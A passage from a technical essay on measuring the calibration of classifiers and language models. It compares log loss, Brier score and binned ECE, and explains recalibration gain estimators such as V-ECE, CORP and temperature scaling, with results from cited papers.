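The size of the adjustment affects the score. If 1% of test images have a label with probability 0, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the log loss by about 0.04. That is nearly half the improvement from temperature scaling for the ViT, so a paper that makes this adjustment should state the value of ε.

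Both methods roughly halved the ViT's ECE but lowered its accuracy and worsened its Brier score, which stays finite without any adjustment. Their outputs depend only on the original predictions, so they can't have improved refinement, but they could have worsened it by merging predictions.

Guo and colleagues saw the same conflict with finite log losses, although they don't explain how they treated probabilities of zero. For a 161-layer network on ImageNet, histogram binning lowered ECE from 6.28% to 4.52%, but log loss rose from 0.934 to 1.472 and the share of wrong answers rose from 22.6% to 48.3%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels instead of 1,000, histogram binning lowered both ECE and log loss for four of the five networks.

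### Changing a single temperature

Temperature scaling is a stricter test because it can't change refinement error over the full list of labels. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it lowered log loss for all 19 combinations of model and dataset, and ECE for 18 of them. The exception was a classifier of Reuters news articles, whose ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%, a difference equivalent to little more than one of the 2,189 test articles.

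Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019) report a clearer exception in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*. They fitted a temperature for a Wide ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Log loss on the validation images was lowest at a temperature of 0.952. But on both the validation and test images, adaptive calibration error (their name for a top-label error with equal-count bins) was lower at a temperature of 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

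The change in temperature is small. It raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.91 if all the remaining probability is on one other label, and to 0.93 if it is spread evenly over 99 other labels.

Sampling error could explain much of this result, because the validation set had only 1,000 images. If a calibrated model gave every top choice a confidence of 0.90, the fitted temperature would have a standard error of about 0.015 to 0.05, depending on how the remaining probability was spread. The value of 0.952 is therefore about one to three standard errors below 1. Chance alone would also give a calibrated model a calibration error of about 0.03 with 1,000 images, ten bins and confidences around 0.8.

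But the two measures can prefer different temperatures even with unlimited data. Consider a yes-or-no task in which a model predicts 0.80 for 70% of cases and 0.99 for the other 30%. The event occurs in 80% of the first group and 95% of the second. Log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.2:

| Temperature | Predictions | KL calibration error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.99 | 0.0124 | 0.012 |
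| 1.2 | 0.76 and 0.98 | 0.0075 | 0.037 |

The higher temperature triples the ECE but cuts the KL calibration error by 40%. KL divergence penalises the 0.99 prediction heavily because the model gives the other outcome a probability of 1% when it occurs in 5% of cases. Softening that prediction reduces the KL error by more than the new error in the larger group adds. ECE counts every percentage point equally, so it is lower when the larger group is left unchanged. There are only two labels and refinement is fixed, so the disagreement comes entirely from the difference between KL and absolute error.

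With more than two labels, top-label calibration can also get worse while calibration over the full list improves, as in the earlier three-label example. Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the top-label KL calibration error is never larger than that of the full list.

Patel and colleagues suggest searching for the temperature that gives the lowest calibration error on a validation set. The temperature is then chosen using the same measure that is reported, but it depends on the bins.

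### Fitting to a calibration error instead

In 2021, Archit Karandikar and colleagues proposed soft calibration error (SoftECE), a smoother alternative to binned calibration error. SoftECE divides each case among neighbouring bins according to its distance from their centres. The error therefore changes gradually as a prediction changes, so standard training methods can minimise it.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, compared log loss with SoftECE and a further smoothed version of it. They fitted a single temperature with each objective. They also fitted their own method, SMART, which chooses a temperature for each image from its margin, the gap between its two largest logits. A small neural network with 49 parameters converts the margin into a temperature. On ImageNet, the resulting ECE with 15 bins was:

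| Model | Recalibration | Fitted by log loss | Fitted by SoftECE | Fitted by smoothed SoftECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | One temperature | 2.04% | 3.16% | 2.12% |
| ResNet-50 | SMART | 0.93% | 0.65% | 0.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | One temperature | 3.73% | 3.10% | 3.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | SMART | 3.62% | 0.89% | 0.48% |

Fitting a single temperature by SoftECE gave a lower ECE than fitting it by log loss for the ViT, but a higher one for ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier. Minimising a calibration error directly doesn't guarantee a lower ECE, because the soft error on the fitting data differs from the binned error on the test data. The objective mattered much more with SMART, where fitting by log loss gave the ViT an ECE more than seven times as high as fitting by smoothed SoftECE.

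Guo, Tao and colleagues also tracked SMART while fitting it with log loss on another vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Test log loss fell throughout the 80 epochs (passes through the fitting data), but ECE began to rise after epoch 30. Between epochs 30 and 80, log loss fell by 15% and ECE rose by 8% in relative terms. Scaling with a single temperature gave this model an ECE of 3.93%, and an 8% rise from that level would be about 0.3 percentage points.

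Apart from sampling error, the fall in log loss came from better KL calibration over all 1,000 class probabilities, even as the top-label ECE rose. SMART can't improve refinement because the margin it uses equals ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities, and so adds no information to the original prediction. SMART could make refinement worse only by giving identical outputs to images with different original predictions. This would require all 1,000 logits of one image to be proportional to those of another, apart from an added constant, which will hardly ever happen.

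Guo, Tao and colleagues give a plausible mechanism. Images with similar margins get similar temperatures, but some may be underconfident and others overconfident. A lower temperature helps the underconfident images and makes the others more overconfident. If the gain for the underconfident images is large enough, overall log loss still falls.

They call this a fundamental flaw in fitting by log loss, but their proof supports a weaker conclusion. They prove that, under certain conditions, sharpening the predictions lowers log loss and raises one of the correlations whose maximum is the smooth calibration error. The maximum itself need not rise, so the proof shows only that a lower log loss doesn't guarantee a lower smooth calibration error, as the temperature example above also shows.

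The better objective depends on which probabilities people will use. If they need only the confidence in the top label, the SoftECE fits in the table are clearly better for the ViT. They have more reason to use the log loss fit if they also need the other labels' probabilities.

### Continuing the training

Further training changes the network itself, so refinement can improve or get worse. For example, the log loss and error rate of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 test images both dropped at epoch 250, when the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value. After that, log loss rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

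Their explanation is that once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can only reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. Consistent with this, the best temperature rose throughout training. For a finished network of the same design, temperature scaling lowered test log loss from 1.116 to 0.861 and ECE from 12.67% to 0.96%. Since temperature scaling does not change refinement, at least 0.25 of the original log loss was calibration error.

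In this experiment, log loss conflicted with accuracy. The evidence suggests that calibration worsened along with log loss, so the training curves support log loss as a warning of miscalibration. They don't show how much of the rise in log loss was due to calibration, because refinement could have changed at the same time.

The results also describe the networks of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate, including two non-convolutional designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. Pretraining one family, BiT, on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million had no consistent effect on its ECE after temperature scaling.

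Within most families, however, larger models had lower error rates but slightly higher ECE, even after temperature scaling. Longer pretraining had the same effect on BiT. Log loss closely followed the error rate across the models, so choosing by log loss would tend to favour the larger, slightly worse calibrated ones. This can happen because the larger models separate the labels better. Minderer and colleagues also estimated the harm from errors when a system can decline to answer, as when a doctor reviews uncertain scans. One BiT model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than another's, and its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The more accurate model's errors did less harm as long as the system declined no more than 70% of cases.

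To compare log losses without the influence of accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting log loss from error rate and measured how far each model lay from it. The relationships between model families were similar to those for ECE. This is useful support for log loss, but the method doesn't isolate calibration. Two models with the same error rate can still differ in refinement, for instance if only one of them gives its wrong answers low confidence.

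Later measurements make it harder to attribute good calibration to the transformer design. Guo, Tao and colleagues report ECEs between 5.1% and 6.4% for three transformers on ImageNet before recalibration, compared with 2.5% to 5.4% for three convolutional networks. Temperature scaling raised the confidence of Chidambaram and Ge's ViT, so its ECE of 9.42% came mainly from underconfidence, whereas the problem in 2017 was overconfidence.

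Networks trained on small datasets can still have a lot of easily removed calibration error. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, compared eight training methods and used validation log loss to choose which saved version of each network to test. One method was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already finds easy. Another was their own NeSCal, which encourages a network to make similar predictions for images that it represents similarly. Their test log losses on CIFAR-10 include these:

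| Network | Training method | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary log loss | 0.197 | 0.158 |
| Wide ResNet | Focal loss | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | Focal loss | 0.182 | 0.181 |
| ResNet-50 | NeSCal | 0.184 | 0.170 |

For the Wide ResNet, focal loss gave a log loss 0.040 lower than ordinary training did. Temperature scaling removed almost all of this advantage, so it came almost entirely from better calibration. For ResNet-50, focal loss started with a log loss only 0.002 lower than NeSCal's. Temperature scaling removed more calibration error from NeSCal and left it with the lower log loss, but neither fact could be inferred from the original difference.

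Horowitz and Gal chose their settings by log loss because very strong smoothing can lower ECE while worsening accuracy and log loss. This effect is a milder form of what happened when Chidambaram and Ge gave every image the same confidence.

### Disagreements that depend on the bins

Nobody knows the true calibration error of any of these real classifiers. When log loss and ECE disagree, ECE may simply be wrong.

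Minderer and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, the ECE of BiT models had a nearly linear relation to their error rate, but the number of bins determined whether more accurate models had a higher or a lower ECE. Noise from small bins raises ECE more for less accurate models. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are tested on 40,000 images, one with confidences around 0.75 and the other around 0.90. With 100 equal-count bins, chance alone gives them average ECEs of about 0.017 and 0.012. With 1,000 bins, the averages are about 0.055 and 0.038. This difference in noise can outweigh a real difference in calibration in the other direction.

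The type of bin can matter as much as the number of bins. For the ViT in Chidambaram and Ge's table, histogram binning lowered ECE measured with equal-width bins but raised ECE measured with equal-count bins, and the same happened in four of their five other comparisons. Smoothing instead of binning doesn't remove the problem, because their ranking of recalibration methods could change when they smoothed over too wide a range.

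SMART's results need particular care because its fitting objective uses 15 soft bins and the main test uses 15 ordinary bins. We should expect this to give it some advantage on that test, although SMART also did well with equal-count bins. Its lowest errors, around 0.5%, are close to what noise alone would produce. Even on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences around 0.9 would have an average ECE of about 0.4% with 15 equal-count bins. The difference between 3.62% and 0.48% for ViT-B/16 is far too large to be such noise, but the 8% rise in ECE during the log-loss fit is small enough that different bins might remove it.

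The useless method from Chidambaram and Ge's experiment gives every image the same confidence, so its ECE is the same for any set of bins. We can therefore be sure that top-label calibration improved while log loss more than doubled.

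## Estimating calibration error from the gain in log-likelihood

When two models differ in refinement, their log losses alone can't tell us which is better calibrated. But we can estimate the refinement part of each model's log loss and subtract it. Refinement error is the lowest log loss that recalibration can reach. As Berta and colleagues show in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, it follows that

$$\text{KL calibration error}=\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}(f)]-\min_g\,\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}(g\circ f)],$$

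where g∘f is the model f followed by the recalibration function g, and the minimum runs over all such functions. (The post-processing gap is the same quantity with g limited to gradual adjustments of the logit.) The best recalibration of forecaster B, for example, gives forecaster C's predictions, and the fall in log loss is B's KL calibration error of 0.144.

In practice we have to fit a function ĝ to data, and it will not match C exactly. The fall in expected log loss, or recalibration gain, is then

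$$\text{gain}(\hat g)=\text{KL calibration error}-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,\hat g(f(X)))\bigr].$$

If ĝ changes B's predictions only to 0.95 and 0.05, the gain is 0.124 and we miss 0.021 of the error.

The gain can also underestimate the calibration error when ĝ merges predictions. In the earlier example, where merging four predictions into two gave a perfectly calibrated model, the gain is −0.074, although the original model has a KL calibration error of 0.023. For the gain to be a good estimate, ĝ has to be close to C, and calibrated outputs don't guarantee that.

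### Scoring on held-out cases

With 1,000 test cases, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Split the test cases at random into five folds of 200.
2. For each fold, fit a recalibration function to the predictions and outcomes in the other four folds.
3. Compute the log loss of the original and the recalibrated predictions on the held-out fold.
4. Average the differences over all 1,000 cases.

If $p_i$ is the model's probability for the label that occurred in case i, and $r_i$ is the recalibrated probability from the function fitted without that case's fold, the estimate is

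$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{r_i}{p_i}.$$

The classifier stays the same. The recalibration function can take a whole list of probabilities, so the procedure also works with many labels, where dividing the possible lists into bins quickly becomes impractical.

On average, the estimate is a lower bound on the KL calibration error. The outcome of a held-out case played no part in fitting ĝ, so for that case ĝ is a fixed function of the prediction. No such function can have an expected log loss below the refinement error, so the expected gain is at most the KL calibration error. This holds for every case and therefore for the average. In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues prove the result for any proper score and any way of fitting ĝ, however bad. The proof requires independent cases, so all of one patient's scans belong in the same fold.

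Scoring ĝ on the cases used to fit it removes the guarantee. Suppose the calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions near 0.5, and ĝ returns the observed frequency in each of ten equal-count bins. Those frequencies differ from 0.5 only by chance, but the differences look like an improvement when ĝ is scored on the same outcomes. With k cases per bin, the average gain is about 1/(2k), which is 0.005 here and about 0.05 with 100 bins, although the true error is zero.

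The same chance differences lower ĝ on held-out cases. With five folds, each frequency comes from 80 cases and the average gain is about −0.006. With 100 bins, each frequency would come from eight cases, so some would probably be zero and could make the recalibrated log loss infinite. Functions with few parameters are less prone to both problems. For a calibrated model, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the gain measured on the n cases used for fitting, so temperature scaling, which has one parameter, would add about 0.0005 with 1,000 cases.

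A calibration error can't be negative, so *V-ECE* replaces negative estimates with zero. It does this after averaging over the folds, because zeroing each fold separately would keep estimates that are too high by chance and discard the negative ones that offset them. The replacement always moves the estimate closer to the true value. It weakens the lower bound slightly, because the estimate can now exceed the true error on average, but by no more than the standard deviation of the original estimate.

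Berta and colleagues show that no estimate of the absolute error is unbiased, meaning right on average, even in a very simple case. Suppose a model always predicts 0.5 and the event has an unknown frequency θ. The average of any estimate computed from n outcomes is a polynomial in θ. The absolute error |θ − 0.5| has a kink at 0.5, so it isn't a polynomial, and no estimate can match it on average for every θ. The KL calibration error in this example isn't a polynomial either, so the same argument rules out an unbiased estimate of it. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, which fits with the success of debiasing for squared gaps.

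### Earlier versions

Brümmer and du Preez used a recalibration gain in 2006 to evaluate speaker verification, the task of deciding whether a recording comes from a particular person. They fitted isotonic regression to the test data. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, extended the idea to any proper score and any recalibration function. They call the gain "calibration loss" and recommend fitting the function on held-out data or by cross-validation. *Rethinking Early Stopping* credits them with treating calibration error as a possible reduction in loss, and adds a proof that this reduction equals the divergence between C and the predictions.

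Ferrer and Ramos also express the gain as a percentage of the original loss, which is 31% for forecaster B. They would use it only during development, to decide whether a system needs a recalibration step. They recommend the proper score for choosing between finished systems, since a miscalibrated system with a lower log loss can give more useful probabilities than a calibrated one. If nobody can change the system, they see no practical reason to report its calibration. That seems too strong, because a doctor who learns that events the system rates at 90% happen 80% of the time can make the correction by hand.

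Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, developed a version for yes-or-no events called CORP. It fits isotonic regression to the test data, pooling neighbouring predictions wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the prediction rises, so the data determine the bins. The fitted function minimises every proper score among non-decreasing functions, so it works for both log loss and the Brier score. The amount by which it lowers the score is the miscalibration component, and the rest of the score splits into discrimination and uncertainty, as in Murphy's decomposition. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, restate this decomposition of the Brier score for tasks where a case can have several labels.

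Dimitriadis and colleagues applied CORP to 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger. The ensemble forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always predicting the overall frequency of rain. Recalibrating the ensemble forecast with isotonic regression lowered its score to 0.200, so its miscalibration component was 0.066. The three other forecasts had miscalibration components between 0.017 and 0.022.

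These values are too high on average because CORP fits and scores on the same cases. Isotonic regression can't worsen the score on the data it was fitted to, so the component is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecasts match the observed frequencies in the sample. If 86 perfectly calibrated forecasts all lay close to 0.5, the expected component would still be about 0.015. The 0.066 is well above that, but the other three values are weak evidence of miscalibration.

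Isotonic regression can also miss some calibration error, because it assumes that C never falls as the prediction rises. Model M from the binning example ranks its two groups in the wrong order. The best non-decreasing function gives both groups 0.20, which lowers M's log loss by 0.024, but M's KL calibration error is 0.032. This shortfall would remain even with unlimited data.

### Calibration and refinement during training

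The recalibration gain lets researchers track the calibration and refinement parts of log loss separately while a network trains. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues fitted a new temperature after each epoch. They used the resulting fall in validation log loss as the calibration error and the remaining log loss as the refinement error. They fitted and scored each temperature on the same validation images, which they acknowledge biases the estimates. With one parameter and the 5,000 validation images they set aside from CIFAR-10, the bias should be only about 0.0001.

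The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had its lowest calibration error and lowest refinement error at different epochs, and neither was the epoch with the lowest log loss. Refinement error was lowest at a later epoch, where the log loss before scaling was higher. A likely reason is that overconfidence, which Guo and colleagues saw growing late in training, can get worse while the network is still improving at telling the classes apart.

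Temperature scaling may not remove all miscalibration, and this method would count the remainder as refinement error, so the exact position of each minimum is uncertain. The practical advice is to choose the epoch with the lowest validation log loss after temperature scaling, then scale the chosen network. This can be tested without knowing exactly where the minima are. Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Choosing the epoch this way generally gave a lower test log loss than choosing it by ordinary validation log loss and scaling afterwards. It was also more reliable than choosing by validation accuracy.

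They ran a similar test on 196 tabular datasets, with boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. On most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing the epoch by log loss after temperature scaling helped. Choosing it by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after scaling. The results for small datasets were noisier, as expected when the same few validation cases are used both to fit the temperature and to choose the epoch.

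The two minima can also differ in logistic regression. Berta and colleagues analysed a model of two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs, where temperature scaling removes all the calibration error, so the gain equals that error exactly. The regularisation strength that minimises calibration error generally doesn't minimise refinement error. In one example with half as many inputs as training cases, choosing the strength that minimises refinement error and then recalibrating lowers the final log loss by 2%. The calculated reduction is as large as 25% in other settings. Which error reaches its minimum first depends partly on how the useful information is spread over the inputs.

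### Estimating absolute gaps

A gain in log loss estimates KL calibration error, and a gain in Brier score estimates the average squared gap. Most papers report absolute gaps, and Berta and colleagues prove in *V-ECE* that no single proper score can produce them. They get round this by using a different proper score for each value of the prediction. For yes-or-no events, the estimate simplifies to

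$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,(y_i-f(x_i)),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the recalibrated probability is higher than the original, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if they are equal. Wherever ĝ moves the prediction in the right direction, the average contribution is exactly |f(X) − C|.

The size of the move doesn't affect the estimate. If ĝ changes forecaster B's 0.99 to 0.95 instead of 0.9, the direction is still right, and the estimate still averages 0.09, B's true absolute error. But the gain in log-likelihood falls from 0.144 to 0.124.

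The difference is greatest for models that are already close to calibrated. Suppose all of a model's predictions are near 0.5 and 0.012 too low, which makes its KL calibration error about 0.00029. With 2,000 test cases and five folds, we fit a single shift to 1,600 cases at a time. Chance errors in the fitted shift add about 0.00031 to the log loss on average, so the expected gain is roughly zero even though the fitted function has the right form. The absolute estimate depends only on the direction of the fitted shift, which is right about 83% of the time, and it recovers about two-thirds of the 0.012 on average.

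### Tests against a known calibration error

To test *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues needed realistic predictions with a known C. They used eight kinds of model on each of 22 yes-or-no datasets and 21 datasets with 3 to 26 labels, which gave 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers. For each classifier, they used separate data to fit TabICLv2, a large pretrained model for tabular data, to the relation between predictions and outcomes. They then treated the fitted relation as the truth and drew new labels for the test cases from it, so C was known exactly for the redrawn labels. They drew the labels three times for each classifier, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases.

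They compared 17 estimators on the binary classifiers and five on the multiclass ones. The version of V-ECE they recommend uses five folds, and its recalibration function starts with temperature scaling and adds corrections from boosted decision trees. The other estimators included binned ECE with 15 bins, the debiased estimate for squared gaps, kernel smoothing, isotonic regression and V-ECE with simpler recalibration functions.

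Most estimators fitted on the evaluation data overestimated the binary absolute error in 69% to 98% of the draws. The held-out versions overestimated it in 13% to 34%, or 6% to 27% according to the paper's appendix. Some overestimates are expected because the lower bound holds only on average.

The appendix also shows that the same recalibration function can give very different estimates depending on how it is scored. When isotonic regression was fitted and scored on the same cases, as in CORP, the median estimate was 1.97 times the true absolute error, compared with 0.74 times under cross-validation. For the squared error, which CORP measures with the Brier score, the figures were 4.31 and 0.21.

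V-ECE's typical shortfall depended strongly on the kind of error. The main text and the appendix give different medians for some of them:

| Calibration error | Median estimate ÷ true error, main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, absolute gap | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Binary, squared gap | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Multiclass, sum of absolute gaps | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Multiclass, Euclidean distance | 0.71 | 0.70 |
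| Multiclass, squared Euclidean distance | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The theory covers KL calibration error, but Berta and colleagues left it out of the five errors they tested and don't explain why. One reason may be that many of these classifiers, especially tree ensembles, give some labels a probability of exactly zero, which makes KL calibration error infinite if any of those labels can occur. The squared errors provide the closest evidence because they also require ĝ to match C, not just fall on the correct side of the prediction. The results for them suggest that a gain in log loss would also miss much of the error in well-calibrated models, but nobody has measured how much.

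V-ECE was the most accurate estimator for all three multiclass errors. The only multiclass competitor from outside the V-ECE family, a kernel estimator, was too high in 99% of the draws. V-ECE's advantage was smaller on the binary tasks. For the absolute error, a version of V-ECE with a three-parameter recalibration function did slightly better, and ordinary binned ECE with 15 equal-count bins matched V-ECE in the main text, though V-ECE was significantly more accurate in the appendix. For the squared error, the debiased estimate was less accurate than V-ECE in the main text and tied with it in the appendix.

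An estimator can be accurate for each model and still rank the models incorrectly. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models on each dataset by estimated and by true calibration error, and scored the agreement between the two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order. For the binary absolute error, V-ECE scored 0.62. A smoothed estimate and one based on isotonic regression, both fitted on the evaluation data, scored 0.73 and 0.72. Both overestimate the error, but an overestimate shared by all eight models doesn't change their order. For multiclass models, V-ECE gave the most accurate rankings, with scores of about 0.8.

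The test with redrawn labels also has limits. If TabICLv2 fitted some noise, the artificial C is rougher than the real one and harder for every estimator to recover. All the classifiers worked on tabular data, so the shortfalls could differ for image or language models. Many of the binary classifiers were already nearly calibrated, with a median absolute error of 0.012.

### The choice of recalibration function

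One objection is that this method replaces an arbitrary choice of bins with an arbitrary choice of recalibration function. Ferrer and Ramos partly agree. A small gain may mean that the model is well calibrated or that the recalibration function is poor, and they write that no calibration metric is immune to this problem. Kängsepp and colleagues describe a trade-off between overfitting and rigidity in choosing the number of bins, and the same trade-off applies to any recalibration function. Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that everyone should use isotonic regression instead of choosing their own function. This makes results reproducible, but a fixed choice can still be bad, as with model M.

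*V-ECE* offers a better answer because every held-out gain is, on average, a lower bound on the calibration error, so the recalibration function with the larger expected gain gives the tighter bound. Kängsepp and colleagues prove a more exact result: if one recalibration function has a lower expected loss than another, it is closer to C by the same amount. We can't choose between binnings this way when we compute the error on the same data that fill the bins, because a higher binned ECE may be only noise. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, likewise proposes comparing estimators of the squared calibration error by their expected loss, so that we can use data to choose between them.

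Berta and colleagues used this rule, with the real labels, to choose V-ECE's recalibration function. They kept 149 binary and 150 multiclass classifiers with detectable calibration error and ranked the candidate functions by held-out estimate. Temperature scaling with boosted trees had the best average rank for all five errors. On the multiclass tasks, its average rank was 2.0 out of four, compared with 2.4 to 2.5 for the runner-up. On the binary absolute error, the six candidates ranked nearly equally, since even a histogram often gets the direction of the error right.

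On a single dataset, each estimate is noisy, so someone who tries twenty functions and reports the largest gain will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. The largest of several lower bounds can then exceed the true error on average. Choosing the function using only the fitting folds avoids this, because the held-out fold doesn't affect the choice. The proof allows any such procedure, including one that compares many functions and keeps the best.

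The estimate can still be too low, and for a real model we don't know by how much. A gain of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model is calibrated. In the earlier example, where it always rains when the forecast is 0.50001 and never when it is 0.50002, no function fitted to a finite sample would find the pattern, so the estimate would be close to zero even though the model's KL calibration error is 0.693.

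Underestimation can also reverse a comparison between two models. The logistic regression in the earlier counterexample has a KL calibration error of 0.078, but temperature scaling estimates it as zero. Suppose a second forecaster predicts 0.95 or 0.05 where the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. Temperature scaling correctly estimates this forecaster's error as 0.021, so the forecaster looks worse calibrated than the logistic regression. With enough data, isotonic regression gives gains of 0.078 for the logistic regression and 0.021 for the forecaster, which is the right order. We could detect the underestimate without knowing C, because isotonic regression would have a larger held-out gain than temperature scaling on the logistic regression.

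## What published evaluations report

When two models differ in refinement, a reader needs both a proper score and a calibration error to see what changed. Published evaluations often report only one, or use one as a substitute for the other.

### Accuracy and ECE without a proper score

Chidambaram and Ge reviewed seven influential papers, each with at least 100 citations. Five of them report only accuracy, ECE and closely related metrics. One of these five, by Thulasidasan and colleagues, drew attention to Mixup, which trains networks on blends of two images, as a way to improve calibration. Two others are about ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and two are early studies of language models. The remaining two papers, by Guo and colleagues and by Minderer and colleagues, concentrate on ECE in the main text, and Guo and colleagues put their log losses in an appendix.

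Chidambaram and Ge chose well-known papers to show that the habit exists, so we can't infer from their list how common it is. They don't dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

Accuracy and ECE can both look good while refinement gets much worse, as happened when they gave every image the same confidence. They therefore advise researchers to always report a proper score alongside the calibration error, and to choose a calibration error that matches the score. The match for log loss is KL calibration error, and for the Brier score it is the average squared gap. Subtracting the matching calibration error from the score leaves the refinement error. This does not work for log loss and the usual ECE, because ECE measures absolute gaps.

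### Recommendations from medical imaging

The most detailed published advice comes from biomedical image analysis. In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) present recommendations that more than 70 experts developed over two and a half years, using repeated surveys to reach agreement. They had planned to leave out calibration because the field was young and changing fast, but added it after readers of a draft asked for it.

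Their recommendations depend on the question that the researcher wants to answer:

| Question | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Which recalibration method works best on one fixed classifier? | Brier score, kernel calibration error or kernel-based ECE |
| Which of several classifiers is best calibrated? | Kernel calibration error or kernel-based ECE, or a separate error for each class if some classes matter more |
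| Which classifier gives the best probabilities overall? | Brier score or log loss |

The two kernel measures avoid bins by comparing or averaging cases with similar predictions. Kernel calibration error can be estimated without bias, but its values are hard to interpret, and the user has to choose the kernel, the function that defines "similar".

The Brier score appears in the first row but not in the second because it mixes calibration with discrimination. Maier-Hein and colleagues reason that this is not a problem when the classifier is fixed, since discrimination then stays the same. Their argument is nearly the rule proved earlier for models with equal refinement, and it also applies to log loss. But the recalibration must also be invertible. They describe recalibration methods as "typically" invertible, but isotonic regression and histogram binning are not.

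The distinction also helps with the disagreement mentioned at the start. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, the companion publication, accepts log loss for the "relative assessment of calibration". This is sound when comparing invertible recalibrations of one classifier, but not when comparing classifiers in general.

*h-calibration* (2025) compares recalibration methods using ten top-label measures and several others. It argues that log loss and the Brier score don't directly reflect calibration because discrimination also affects them. This objection is correct in general, but it is weakest when comparing recalibration methods.

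### Which probability a language model gives

For an image classifier, it is clear which probabilities to score. A language model writes text, and researchers obtain its confidence in several ways.

For a multiple-choice question, evaluators can read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the tokens A, B, C and D as its next output. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) For an open question, they can ask it many times and group the answers by meaning. If 40 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.8. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

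A model's stated probabilities and its token probabilities can differ greatly in calibration. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on 1,614 questions about future events. Its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.119. They also had the model reason and then answer yes or no, and used the relative probability of the "Yes" token as its forecast. This gave an ECE of 0.265. The AUC was almost the same for both methods (0.655 and 0.656), so the choice of method affected calibration far more than the ranking of the questions. Dai and colleagues suggest that the reasoning pushes the token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

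Log loss can be infinite for two of these methods. This happens when a model states 100% confidence in a wrong answer, or when none of its 50 sampled answers is correct. This is probably one reason studies of stated confidence tend to use the Brier score.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between sampled answers in more than 650 evaluations. The models had 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters and included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned versions. Two of the datasets contained mathematics questions and two contained factual questions. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

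For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model and grouped them by meaning, using another language model when simple text matching was not enough. They took the most common answer's share of the 50 as the model's confidence and checked whether that answer was correct. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, which smooths over neighbouring confidences instead of using bins.

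Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also harmed calibration in mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, even though many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

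One comparison tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at three stages of training. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the version then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the conjecture described earlier, that training a large network to minimise log loss, as base models are trained, should remove any miscalibration the network could easily learn to correct. A language model would make such a correction by lowering the probability of every wording of an overconfident answer. Fine-tuning on example answers also minimises log loss, but DPO doesn't minimise a proper loss, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards. The Mistral results are consistent with this, though DPO also used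 new training data, which could have contributed.

These results support a link between likelihood training and calibration, but they don't establish that ranking models by likelihood ranks them by calibration. Among base models without step-by-step reasoning, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy. If the more accurate models also have lower log loss, as we would expect, most of the difference in their log loss comes from refinement.

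### Do proper scores and ECE rank language models alike?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, report both kinds of measure for 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private. Some require spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic, others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, and a quarter ask for facts that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that its answer was right. A human volunteer answered them once, with a minute per question.

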